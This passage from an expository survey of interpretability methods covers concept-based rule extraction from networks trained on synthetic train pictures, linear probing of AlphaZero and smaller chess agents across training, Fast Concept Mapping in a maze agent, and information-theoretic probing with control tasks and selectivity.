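| 6 about whole trains | 99.8 / 100 | 98.8 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 |
| 10 about wagons | 94.6 / 94.4 | 97.5 / 96.7 | 98.2 / 99.0 |
| 5 that are insufficient | 50.2 / 50.0 | 92.5 / 92.7 | 76.8 / 77.0 |

The scores of about 99% are weaker evidence than they look, because the main networks were right about 99% of the time. A correct description of the trains, combined with perfect readouts, would agree with them on about 99% of pictures whatever they computed inside. Fidelity to the network and fidelity to the dataset can differ widely only when a main network makes systematic mistakes. A good rule for the imaginary hexagon network, for example, would score high on the first and low on the second. Such a network would test the method much better, but none of the three train networks was inaccurate enough to do so.

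The wagon concepts show that a correct rule need not be an intelligible one. For type A, the search produced:

type A = (has a passenger car or has no freight wagon) and (has a reinforced car or has no passenger car)

This rule picks out the same trains as "war train or empty train", though it looks nothing like it. If a train has a passenger car, the second bracket requires a reinforced car, which makes it a war train. If it has no passenger car, the first bracket rules out freight wagons too, so all its wagons are empty. A person would need a minute with pencil and paper to see this. The rule would score 100% on the true labels, but the average for network A was 94.4%, with a spread of 11 points over the 20 repetitions, so some repetitions must have produced much worse rules.

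A rule can also have high fidelity and still omit part of what the main network does. The wagon-level rule for type B required a long passenger car, or at least three wagons of which at least two carry freight. This excludes a train with just two short passenger cars, which is type B under the ontology. The rule's fidelity to network B still averaged 97.5%, perhaps because such trains are uncommon in the pictures.

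### Missing concepts and inaccurate readouts

The insufficient set contained "long freight train", "has a long wagon", "has a passenger car", "has at least two passenger cars" and "has at least three wagons". None of these identifies a reinforced car or an empty train, so the search could not define type A. It returned the rule that every train is type A, which is right for half the pictures in a balanced set.

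The result for network B is more worrying. Its rule was "at least three wagons, or a long freight train", which would classify a train of three empty wagons as type B. That is wrong by the ontology, and the rule doesn't mention passenger cars, yet fidelity averaged 92.5%. Someone who saw only this score might well accept the rule as a fair account of the network.

Ferreira and colleagues also drew 20 random sets of five concepts. Average fidelity fell to 72.6% to the main networks and 71.9% to the dataset. This rules out the possibility that any handful of concepts could reach 99% through coincidences in the pictures, which would have made the high scores much less informative. Low fidelity may also be a sign that researchers have left out a concept the network needs.

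Fidelity can also be low because too few pictures were labelled for the mapping networks. The researchers varied the number of labelled pictures for each mapping network from 50 to 1,200 and kept the same 3,000 pictures for the rule search. Fulde reports a correlation of 0.82 between the mapping networks' average accuracy and fidelity to the main network. Some of this correlation is expected from the procedure, because wrong readouts put false facts into both the search and the test, and a concept that falls below 90% accuracy is dropped. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low fidelity score alone whether they chose the wrong concepts or labelled too few pictures.

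### Fifty networks and four signals

None of these experiments compares networks that solve the same task in different ways. To do that, Ferreira and colleagues added four traffic signals to each train picture, at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. A signal is on if it contains any symbol. The main network had to detect whether any signal in the picture was on.

The researchers arranged the pictures so that whenever a top signal was on, at least one bottom signal was on too, and vice versa. A network could therefore solve the task perfectly using only the top pair or only the bottom pair, and its accuracy would not show which pair it used. They trained 50 main networks, each at least 90% accurate, and looked for a rule for each one.

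They first ran the search with the dataset's own labels for the four signals in place of the mapping networks' readouts. All 50 networks received the same rule:

on = bottom left on, or bottom right on

The matching rule for the top signals fits the labels equally well. Fulde explains that DL-Learner, the search program, is deterministic, so it broke the tie the same way every time. The rule correctly described the pictures but could not distinguish one network from another.

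The rules based on the mapping networks' readouts varied. Leite and colleagues report that, of the 50 networks, 11 (22%) received the rule with the two top signals, 21 (42%) received the rule with the two bottom signals, and 18 (36%) received other combinations.

Some of these other combinations may describe their networks correctly. When any signal is on, the left, right or both are on at the top, and likewise at the bottom, which makes nine possible patterns. Suppose these nine are equally common and all the signals are off in half of the pictures. A network that uses only the top left and bottom right signals will miss only the pattern in which just the other two are on. It will be right on 94.4% of pictures, enough to pass the 90% requirement. A network that uses a single signal would reach only 83.3%, which is too low. But an odd combination could also arise because the mapping network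 for one signal failed.

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the mapping networks are needed for the rules to reflect what each main network does. The comparison supports at least part of this. The rules differed even though the task, the kind of picture and the search program stayed the same, so the differences must have come from the readouts. To attribute them to the main networks, one would also want to train new mapping networks on the same main network and get the same rule. If the rule changed, some of the differences would come from the mapping networks' own training.

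The tie also makes the bottom rule weaker evidence than the top rule. If a main network encoded all four signals clearly, both rules would fit and DL-Learner would return the bottom one, as it did with the labels. Some of the 21 "bottom" networks may therefore encode, and even use, all four signals. A tie cannot explain the 11 "top" networks, where the readouts for the top signals must have fitted the outputs better. The difference could still be small, because a few more errors in the bottom readouts would be enough to make DL-Learner return the top rule.

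### What a failed readout shows

The claim that 11 networks used only the top signals is an inference from their rules, which don't include the bottom signals. But a concept can be missing from a rule for two reasons, and each supports a different conclusion.

The concept may be missing from the rule because it was redundant. The search favors short rules, and once a rule contains both top signals, the bottom ones add nothing. The same happened with the trains, where the rules used about 3 of the 11 concepts although many more were readable. If the concept was left out for this reason, its absence doesn't indicate whether the network uses it.

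Alternatively, the mapping network may have scored below 90%, so the concept was never available to the search. This is better evidence, but its strength depends on the threshold. Even if the main network ignores the top signals, its output carries some information about them, because the top left signal can be on only when the answer is "on". Under the same assumptions as before, a mapping network for "top left on" that merely copied the main network's output would be right every time the signal was on. When the signal was off, it would be wrong in a quarter of cases, those in which only the top right signal was lit at the top. It would score 87.5% on a balanced test set, so a score of 88% would not be evidence that the network encodes the top left signal separately. The 90% threshold is only just high enough to exclude such a copy, which could pass if the two top signals usually lit up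 together.

A mapping network may also fail even when the main network uses the concept. A single unit may be too simple to detect it, 800 labels may be too few, or the mapping network may take its input from the wrong units. Fulde gives the example of a network that recognises airplanes and a mapping network for "wing". The first layers respond to lines and curves, which also occur in tables and canopies, so a mapping network that takes its input only from those layers will probably do badly, even if a later layer encodes wings clearly.

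Fulde objects that Ferreira and colleagues offer no strategy for choosing the activations. Input Reduce, from the earlier train study, partly addresses this, but it can stop before reaching a concept that only an early layer encodes. Leite and colleagues themselves list neuron selection as future work. A more powerful mapping network could make up for a poor choice of units, but Fulde warns that it could also give a false picture of what the main network computes.

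The signals experiment is partly protected against these failures. If the mapping networks were too weak for signals in general, or the signals were too small to detect, the mapping networks should have failed on all 50 main networks. Instead, the bottom signals appeared in the rules for many networks and the top signals in the rules for others. This makes it more likely that the networks encode different things, though a network might still encode a signal in a form or place that this kind of mapping network cannot read.

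Reading one layer at a time would make a mapping network's failure more informative. The main network computes its output from the last hidden layer alone. If that layer carried nothing about the top signals beyond what the bottom signals reveal, the output could depend on the top signals only through that shared information. No mapping network can prove that the information is absent. But if several kinds of mapping network, including nonlinear ones, read the top signals easily from the convolutional layers and all failed on the last hidden layer, the main network had most likely discarded those signals.

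A successful readout also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, as the two-bit network showed earlier. In their abstract, Ferreira and colleagues claim evidence that the rules are faithful to the "representations learned by the neural networks". That claim is about what the networks encode, and the experiment supports it better than it supports the stronger claim that 11 networks relied only on the top pair. Pictures that break the dataset's pattern would test the stronger claim directly. If only the bottom signals are on, a network that relies on the top pair should output "off". Editing the activations would also test it.

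### Would it work outside the train pictures?

The main objection to the study as a whole is that its task is artificial. Fulde argues that only a few features matter in the train pictures, and that these are nearly discrete. For example, a wagon either contains a circle or doesn't, and a network can easily learn to tell the two cases apart. The mapping networks then reach accuracies that Fulde calls unrealistically high. Since the rules' fidelity rises with that accuracy, they might be much less faithful for photographs.

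A linear model barely beat guessing on the raw pixels, so the pictures are hard in at least one sense. But this only partly answers the objection, because concepts may still be far easier for a network to separate in drawn trains than in photographs of streets or tumours. The later study of probe data by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues included photographs, but it tested single concepts, not rules built from them.

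Rules are more fragile than single readouts because each rule combines several readouts. If a rule needs three concepts, and each is read out with 90% accuracy and independent errors, all three readouts will be right on only about 73% of inputs. Not every error changes the rule's answer, but an accuracy threshold that seems strict for one concept is still fairly loose for a rule.

The search program may not scale to larger tasks either. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applies a similar search, with far more background knowledge, to a network trained on photographs of scenes. It uses a different program, ECII, because DL-Learner "does not quite scale" to that size. It also aims only to label each neuron, not to find a rule that reproduces the network's output. One neuron, for example, received the label "footboard and chain".

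Fulde also doubts that people could label enough concepts for a network that recognises thousands of things, and expects the method to suit narrow fields where experts can list the relevant concepts, such as particular medical diagnoses or factory inspection. Leite and colleagues name harder datasets as the next step. Fulde reports that Ferreira and colleagues also suggest replacing the fixed rules with probabilistic ones that take each mapping network's accuracy into account. A concept with 89% accuracy would then count for slightly less than one with 91%, instead of being left out of the rules as if the network didn't encode it.

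## Concepts in game-playing agents at successive stages of training

The train networks were all accurate, so researchers could not use them to study how a readout changes as a network gets better at its task. They can study this in game-playing agents by saving checkpoints during training and probing each one. An agent is a program that chooses actions. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and adjust their weights according to a reward, such as winning. An agent may start out choosing moves almost at random and end up stronger than any person.

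In *Towards Explaining Actions of Learning Agents*, Rodrigues, Knorr and colleagues (2023) propose concept mapping for this purpose. They argue that it applies to any agent's network, whether trained with rewards or labelled examples, because mapping networks need only the trained network's activations. They think the bottleneck will probably be designing the mapping networks, so they automate this with neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the one that works best.

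The procedure carries over to agents in this way, but an agent's activations may not contain the concepts people look for. Architecture search also makes checkpoints harder to compare. If the search finds a better design for a late checkpoint than for an early one, the score rises even if the concept has become no easier to read. A fair comparison would need at least the same search, with the same number of attempts and the same labels, at every checkpoint. The best-known study of how readouts change during training avoids this problem by using one simple kind of probe throughout.

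### Probing AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learns chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before each move. The network then learns to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games.

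McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network without its search. They chose AlphaZero because it never trains on human games and, with its search, plays better than any person. Earlier successes in finding human concepts had an obvious explanation. A network that classifies photographs, for example, may encode human concepts because people took the photographs and chose the classes.

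The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates a position by combining separate scores for material, king safety, threats and other features. They wrote 116 more themselves, including whether a player has both bishops and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Because a program computed the labels, they could use far more examples than the 800 in the train experiments. They used 100,000 training positions for concepts with graded values and at least 50,363 for yes-or-no concepts, all from human games.

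The main part of the network has 20 layers (strictly, blocks of layers), each with 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer of many checkpoints. For a graded concept, training minimises

(1/N) Σ (w·hₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|),

where N is the number of training positions, hₙ holds the activations for position n, and cₙ is the concept's value there. The first part grows with the probe's errors. The second part penalises large weights and drives most of them to exactly zero, so the probe relies on only a few activations. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the weighted sum also passes through the sigmoid function, as in the simplest mapping network.

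For graded concepts the score is r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those made by always predicting the concept's average value:

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The researchers rescaled accuracy on yes-or-no concepts so that random guessing also scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

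The researchers used the same positions and training procedure for every checkpoint. If they had tested the probes on AlphaZero's own games, the positions would have changed as its play improved, and the scores might have changed for that reason alone. With fixed positions, a change in score has to come from the activations. The disadvantage is that AlphaZero might rarely reach some of these human positions in its own games.

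### Which concepts become readable during training

AlphaZero's network trained for a million steps. Many concepts became easier to read from around step 32,000, 3% of the way through, and AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly in this period. Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score for a position, but their predictions began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, so the probe's typical error was less than half the error from always predicting the average.

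The readout for this score levelled off at about 128,000 steps. The researchers had cut the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight adjustments, to a tenth of its previous value at step 100,000. The curve may have flattened partly because the network was changing more slowly, so the plateau does not establish that the network had finished learning about the concept.

Probes can detect some concepts before the network has been trained. They could predict a player's piece count from every layer of every checkpoint, and even from the network's input, which marks the square of each piece. Success in predicting this concept therefore does not show whether AlphaZero has learned anything about chess.

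The difference between the two players' piece counts is more puzzling, because it became predictable only with training even though the information was available in linear form from the beginning. If one set of weights predicts White's count and another predicts Black's, subtracting one set from the other gives weights that predict the difference. The penalty must therefore have stopped the probe from using enough of the input to recover this information. McGrath and colleagues also attribute the result to the penalty and conclude that the trained network represents the difference compactly. A probe with a weaker penalty might well have found the concept much earlier, so the step at which a concept "appears" depends partly on the probe.

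A threat of checkmate is harder to detect from the input, because doing so requires working out where the pieces could move. The readout for this concept improved throughout the layers of the trained network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, instead of leaving that entirely to the search. Each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a bishop's influence takes several layers to cross the board. Captures by nearby pieces therefore become readable in earlier layers than captures from a distance.

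A few concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of them involved pawns. AlphaZero may not encode these concepts, but a probe that can use only a few activations is also at a particular disadvantage with pawns, because there are usually more of them on the board than other pieces.

The researchers repeated the analysis on a second training run, and the concepts developed in much the same way. This makes it less likely that the order in which they appeared was an accident of one set of initial weights.

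McGrath and colleagues also examined how the concepts relate to the network's output. They fitted a linear formula to predict the network's estimate of the result from the true value of each concept in a position. Early in training, material was the main predictor. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late. This describes how AlphaZero's judgements changed, but the evidence is only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues say of their probes. Other researchers have tested more directly whether a network uses a concept, by editing the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello.

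### Concepts that become harder to read

In well-trained AlphaZero networks, probes could read Stockfish's scores for threats, material and material imbalance best at an early layer, and much less well at later layers. One of the material concepts became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps, so someone who probed only the last layer of the finished network might have concluded that AlphaZero never learned it.

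McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts in intermediate calculations and then either discards them or encodes them in a nonlinear form. Each block starts with a copy of the previous block's activations and adds to it, so information tends to persist unless later blocks overwrite or obscure it. A sharp fall therefore means that later blocks changed the activations substantially, but it doesn't show that the network used the concept before the fall, since those blocks could also have overwritten information the network never used.

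Another explanation is that the network still represents material but values it differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's material score includes adjustments for the position, and AlphaZero may learn different ones. The probe would then do worse because its label no longer matches what the network has learned.

The probe's largest errors give some support to this idea. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe on layer 10 of the final checkpoint was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search works differently, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture. The probe's predictions may therefore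 have matched what the network encoded about those positions, even though they were badly wrong by Stockfish's labels.

These were the most extreme errors in the test set, so they provide little evidence about ordinary ones. But they do make it risky to conclude from a low score that the network has not learned the concept. A main network can come to represent a concept more accurately than the labels do, and this is especially likely when an agent learns to play better than the program that supplied its labels.

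### What the baselines rule out

McGrath and colleagues compared their results with two baselines. For one of them, they trained the same kind of probe directly on the network's input, which is 7,616 numbers describing the current position and the seven before it.

A better score on a layer than on the input does not show that training caused the improvement. Each layer has more than twice as many numbers as the input, and the researchers point out that even an untrained network expands the input this way. AlphaZero's earliest checkpoints can serve as an approximation of an untrained network, because their weights have had little time to change. Stockfish's total score was very hard to read from these checkpoints, so random layers cannot explain the later r² of 0.75. One player's piece count was readable throughout, so it shows no improvement that training could explain.

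For the other baseline, the researchers replaced the concept with random numbers from a normal distribution. Any probe should score about zero on these in new positions, so a higher score would suggest a faulty test. This baseline cannot measure how much of a real concept a probe could learn by itself, because real concepts, unlike the random numbers, depend on the position. The comparison with the input is more useful for that, as is keeping the probes linear and sparse.

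### Chess on smaller boards

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke made the task easier by training agents to play chess on smaller boards, of 4 by 5 and 6 by 6 squares, and probed them during training. The agent for the smallest board first learned to encode whether it had a material advantage. Probes could detect a threat to the opponent's queen after roughly 30 training iterations, and a possible mating attack after roughly 50.

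Check is one of the most basic concepts in chess, but a probe had trouble detecting it throughout training, even though the agent learned to play optimally. This surprised Hammersborg and Strümke, and it is a counterexample to the idea that concepts are always easier to read from better networks. For the agent on the 6 by 6 board, the readout for check was also weak at first, but it improved throughout training.

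Results differed again on the full-sized board. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) reports probes for nine concepts at 12 stages of a chess model's training. Check was the first concept the model encoded strongly, followed by threats to either player's queen. The results closely resembled those for AlphaZero.

Check was thus hard to detect on the 20-square board, became gradually easier to detect on the 36-square board, and appeared first on the 64-square board. This may be because a 4 by 5 board allows so few positions that an agent can learn good moves for each kind of position without representing check in general, whereas a general representation would save more work on a larger board. But this comparison rests on three agents, and nobody varied board size alone. A larger board also brings more varied positions and longer training, and the full-sized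 model may have differed in design.

Skill alone cannot explain the pattern, because the agent with the weakest readout played perfectly. A full-sized board is not enough either, since the linear probe for check did badly on Allen's small network, which also received positions from ordinary chess. The scores are hard to compare directly, but the result suggests that a difficult game does not produce a concept unless the network has enough capacity and training to form it and its task requires it.

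### A readout from five images

Unlike concept mapping, Fast Concept Mapping does not train a classifier. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) named the method after "fast mapping", children's ability to associate a new word with its meaning after very few examples.

The main network controlled an agent in Obstacle Tower, a simulated three-dimensional maze whose rooms are connected by doors. A separate network predicted what the agent would encounter next and inferred which action it had just taken. The agent received a larger reward when these predictions were worse, but no reward for reaching the next level. It could therefore get more reward by going through doors and finding unfamiliar rooms, although nobody labelled doors for it.

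To read a concept, such as a door to the next level, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Show the network five images that contain the concept and record the 256 activations of its last hidden layer. Count a unit as active if the size of its activation is above that unit's average.
2. Find every pair of units that are active together in an image, and count in how many of the five images each pair occurs.
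3. Keep the ten most frequent pairs, with weights based on these counts that add up to 1.
4. For a new image, add up the weights of those pairs whose units are both active. If the total is above 0.2, classify the concept as present.

In one test image, six of the ten pairs for "level door" were active, with a total weight of 0.66, so the method classified the door as present. One example image was enough to detect level doors significantly better than chance. The researchers needed additional labelled images to choose the threshold, but the same setting worked for all the concepts.

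Clay and colleagues tested six concepts, using 250 images with each concept and 250 without it. They compared the agent with a classifier trained on labels for the concepts and with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. All three had the same design up to the layer the researchers read. The method worked better on the agent than on the autoencoder for all six concepts, and about as well on the agent as on the classifier.

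They also tried random vectors of zeros and ones, which the agent easily outperformed. These vectors were unrelated to the images and could only produce chance results, so an untrained copy of the agent's network would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison with the autoencoder is more informative, though the readout may suit the agent's activations particularly well. On average, only 8 of the agent's 256 units were active at once, while the autoencoder's activations were much denser. But the classifier's activations were also much denser, and the method worked well with them, so density alone probably doesn't explain the autoencoder's poor results.

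The agent's weak points are more relevant to the effect of training. Of the six concepts, "key" and "key door" were the hardest to extract. The agent could open ordinary doors and reach the fifth level, but it had trouble picking up the key it needed to continue from there. Clay and colleagues conclude that it had not yet learned to encode keys well because it had not yet learned to use them.

This link between skill and readability within a single agent is plausible, but it is based on only two concepts at one stage of training. A key may also be harder to recognise in an image than a large door. Training the agent until it used keys reliably, then repeating the readout with the same images, could test the link.

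### Whether harder tasks lead to human concepts

These studies bear on a wider disagreement about how difficult tasks affect what a network learns. d'Aquin (2023) writes in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* that researchers expect a network to learn relevant abstractions as a side effect of solving a sufficiently complex problem. The reasoning is that a network cannot memorise an answer for every situation in a complex task, so it benefits from computing intermediate quantities that help in many situations. In chess, one such quantity might be the safety of the king.

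But the most useful quantities may not be ones that people have named. A harder task may leave more room for solutions that no person has thought of, particularly once the network plays better than people do. McGrath and colleagues noted that none of the earlier networks in which researchers had found human concepts exceeded human performance, and that those networks might have been easier to interpret because they were relatively simple.

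AlphaZero is good evidence that superhuman play is compatible with readable human concepts. It is weaker evidence that difficulty produces them, because the study had no easier version of chess for comparison. Some of the concepts, such as checks and captures, also follow closely from the rules. Any strong player has to deal with them, so we should expect a network to encode something like them whether or not it represents chess as people do. King safety is more informative because the rules don't define it. The small-board experiments did vary the difficulty, and their results for check fit the expectation that harder tasks encourage intermediate concepts. The result for the curious agent in the maze fits too, since doors mattered for the agent's reward and became readable without any labels.

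The case of keys, though, suggests that this expectation has a limit. If a task is so hard that the agent hasn't learned to cope with it, it may never form the concepts that would help. Greater difficulty can therefore make a concept more useful but also less likely to have formed after a given amount of training.

Probes find only concepts that people have already defined, so even many successful readouts don't rule out unnamed concepts in the same activations. The gaps in AlphaZero's readouts could reflect such concepts, but they could equally come from the penalty on the weights or from nonlinear encodings. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used a method without labels, which splits the activations into recurring patterns, and found some patterns related to the choice of move. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) went further and looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people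 could learn. Four grandmasters took part, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had also worked on the earlier study. If experts can learn a concept from a network this way, they could in principle label positions for it, and researchers could then train an ordinary probe on those labels.

Most of this evidence dates from 2021 to 2023. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches concepts to single neurons in agents instead of training probes on whole layers. According to the paper, existing techniques for explaining such agents mostly relate inputs to outputs and do not examine the network's internal workings.

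None of the chess studies separates task difficulty from the agent's skill and training time. AlphaZero's skill and training time increased together, so its checkpoints cannot show which of the two a concept depends on. In the comparison between boards, the agents differed in both board size and how close they came to perfect play.

Researchers could separate these factors using agents for the board game Hex. In Hex, two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board, and the rules are the same for any board size. Jones trained Hex agents to measure how performance depends on board size and the amount of computation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed these agents, found results similar to those for chess, and also tested whether the encoded concepts are connected to the agents' behaviour. With enough agents of this kind, researchers could isolate the effect of difficulty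 by comparing readouts on boards of different sizes for agents that are equally close to perfect play. To isolate the effect of training time, they would need agents that play the same board equally well after different amounts of training.

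## What probes find in networks with random weights

Probes could read a player's piece count even from AlphaZero's earliest checkpoints, when training had barely changed the network's weights. This can happen in any network, because calculations with random weights can preserve most of the information in the input.

### The information in random layers

As noted earlier, the activations h cannot reveal more about a concept's label C (present or absent) than the input x does, because the network computes them from x alone:

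I(C; h) ≤ I(C; x).

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h).

H(C) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(C | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a concept present in half of the inputs, H(C) is 1 bit. I(C; h) is then also 1 bit if h always determines the label, and 0 if h is unrelated to the concept. I(C; x) is the same quantity with the input in place of the activations.

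The inequality holds for any weights, trained or random. Training stores general regularities about pictures in the weights, such as those found in 25,000 pictures of trains, but these can't add a fact about a particular picture that the picture lacked.

The two sides are equal if no two inputs produce the same activations, because one could then in principle work out x from h. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves the equality for BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. The proof assumes that BERT never produces the same list for different words or sentences, and the paper points out that even random lists would practically never coincide. The assumption is therefore just as plausible before training as after it.

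Real layers lose some information, for instance when they replace negative values with zero or have too few units. But training doesn't necessarily reduce this loss. A trained classifier may well retain less information about a picture than an untrained copy, because it can discard details its task doesn't require.

A random layer can even make a concept easier to read. Take the earlier example in which a concept is present when two bits differ, so that no flat boundary classifies all four combinations correctly. Suppose that two hidden units happen to start with these weights:

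h1 = max(0, 0.9·x1 − 0.7·x2) and h2 = max(0, −0.4·x1 + 0.8·x2).

The sum h1 + h2 is 0 when both bits are 0 and 0.6 when both are 1, but 0.8 or 0.9 when they differ. A linear probe that checks whether the sum exceeds 0.7 can therefore always tell whether the bits differ, although nobody trained the layer. Many pairs of random units would not work, but a layer with hundreds of units will almost certainly contain some pairs that do.

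### Information or ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues draw a radical conclusion from the equality. If the purpose of probing is to estimate I(C; h), they argue, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is. Any probe gives a lower bound:

I(C; h) ≥ H(C) − L,

where L is the average of −log₂ q, and q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Suppose that H(C) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has L = 0.15, so the activations hold at least 0.85 bits about the concept. A better probe that gives it 0.99 raises the bound to almost 0.99 bits. A simple probe can only underestimate the information, so on this view there is no point in asking whether a probe has read the concept or learned it by itself.

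The argument is also an objection to probing in general. A perfect probe would recover exactly as much information from BERT as from the sentence itself. It would recover the same amount from an untrained copy of BERT, provided that the copy also represents different inputs differently, so its score would be informative about language but not about the network.

The argument is valid, but it assumes perfect probes and unlimited data, and Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far real probes are from that. They tested how well BERT's activations predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in eleven languages, and compared them with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations determine which word they stand for, so in theory they must hold at least as much information as fastText's lists. Yet the estimated information was higher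 for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the mapping from limited data. The scores therefore depend partly on how hard the information is to extract, even with deep probes and a search over 50 designs for each estimate.

Ease of extraction also affects what the main network can use. Each unit in the next layer can only compute a weighted sum and apply a fixed function to it. If a concept is present only in a form that a huge network would need a million examples to decode, the next few layers probably can't use it. A concept that a linear probe can read is available to them in one step. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal this kind of structure, and they recommend studying ease of extraction instead of the amount of information. But they warn that nobody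 had properly defined ease of extraction, and that counting a probe's layers isn't enough.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one definition of how easy a concept is to extract: the fewest bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. Without the activations, 1,000 balanced labels would take 1,000 bits. If a concept is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few batches and the total is much smaller. Two networks that allow the same final accuracy can therefore receive different scores, because one requires more labels to reach it.

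A claim that training made a concept decodable thus has to specify the kind of probe and the number of labels. A probe that uses a single unit and 800 labels may decode the concept much more accurately from a trained network than from an untrained one, but the difference may disappear with unlimited labels and a large enough probe.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn on its own by giving it labels that no language model could have learned. They studied ELMo, an earlier language model, and also trained probes to predict each word's part of speech out of 45 categories.

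The probe could take a shortcut. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it can simply learn that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the network encodes about grammar. Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how easily a probe can do this:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, with common parts of speech drawn more often.
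2. Relabel every sentence, so that each occurrence of a word receives its random label, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels, and test it on other sentences.

The control probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real concept minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives results in per cent for ELMo's first layer.

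| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on parts of speech. But the multilayer probe also gets 92.8% of the meaningless labels right, so it could have scored well on parts of speech mostly by memorising words. The linear probe is much worse at memorising, which makes its 97.2% better evidence that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech in an accessible form. Cutting the multilayer probe's hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and almost quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, is a common way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

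Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network. With a selectivity of 4.5, ELMo may still have contributed more than 4.5 points, because a probe that could have memorised the words didn't necessarily do so.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task isn't much like language. Many real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but each word in the control task has one label, so a look-up table with no learned weights is the ideal solution. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, since people learn vocabulary by memorising it. This is a good argument against choosing the probe with the highest selectivity. It is less persuasive against using control tasks to interpret a score, because anyone claiming that the network encodes grammar needs to know whether memorising words would have been enough to get that score.

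*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, that a probe's score on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. It probes a language model by adding a trained prompt to the input, so that the model itself produces the label. This method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. To explain this, the paper proposes that the network also helps the probe learn random labels. If the probe alone were responsible, it should learn them equally well from any activations, but they are easier to learn from activations that make words easy to identify.

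The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random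 positive example above a random negative one.

### An early test with untrained encoders

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) had already compared trained networks with random ones. As Hewitt and Liang recount, probes on untrained recurrent networks predicted parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones. The trained networks did significantly better only when the probes were given fewer labelled examples. The words in a sentence were also easiest to identify from the untrained networks. With enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise the part of speech of most words, and a network that passes the words along unchanged is ideal for this.

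Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. Their untrained network received the same trained word representations as ELMo but combined them using random weights. They also added a harder concept, for which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically (for a subject, its verb). The table gives results in per cent for the simplest probes.

| Activations | Part of speech | Selectivity | Grammatical dependency | Selectivity |
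|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
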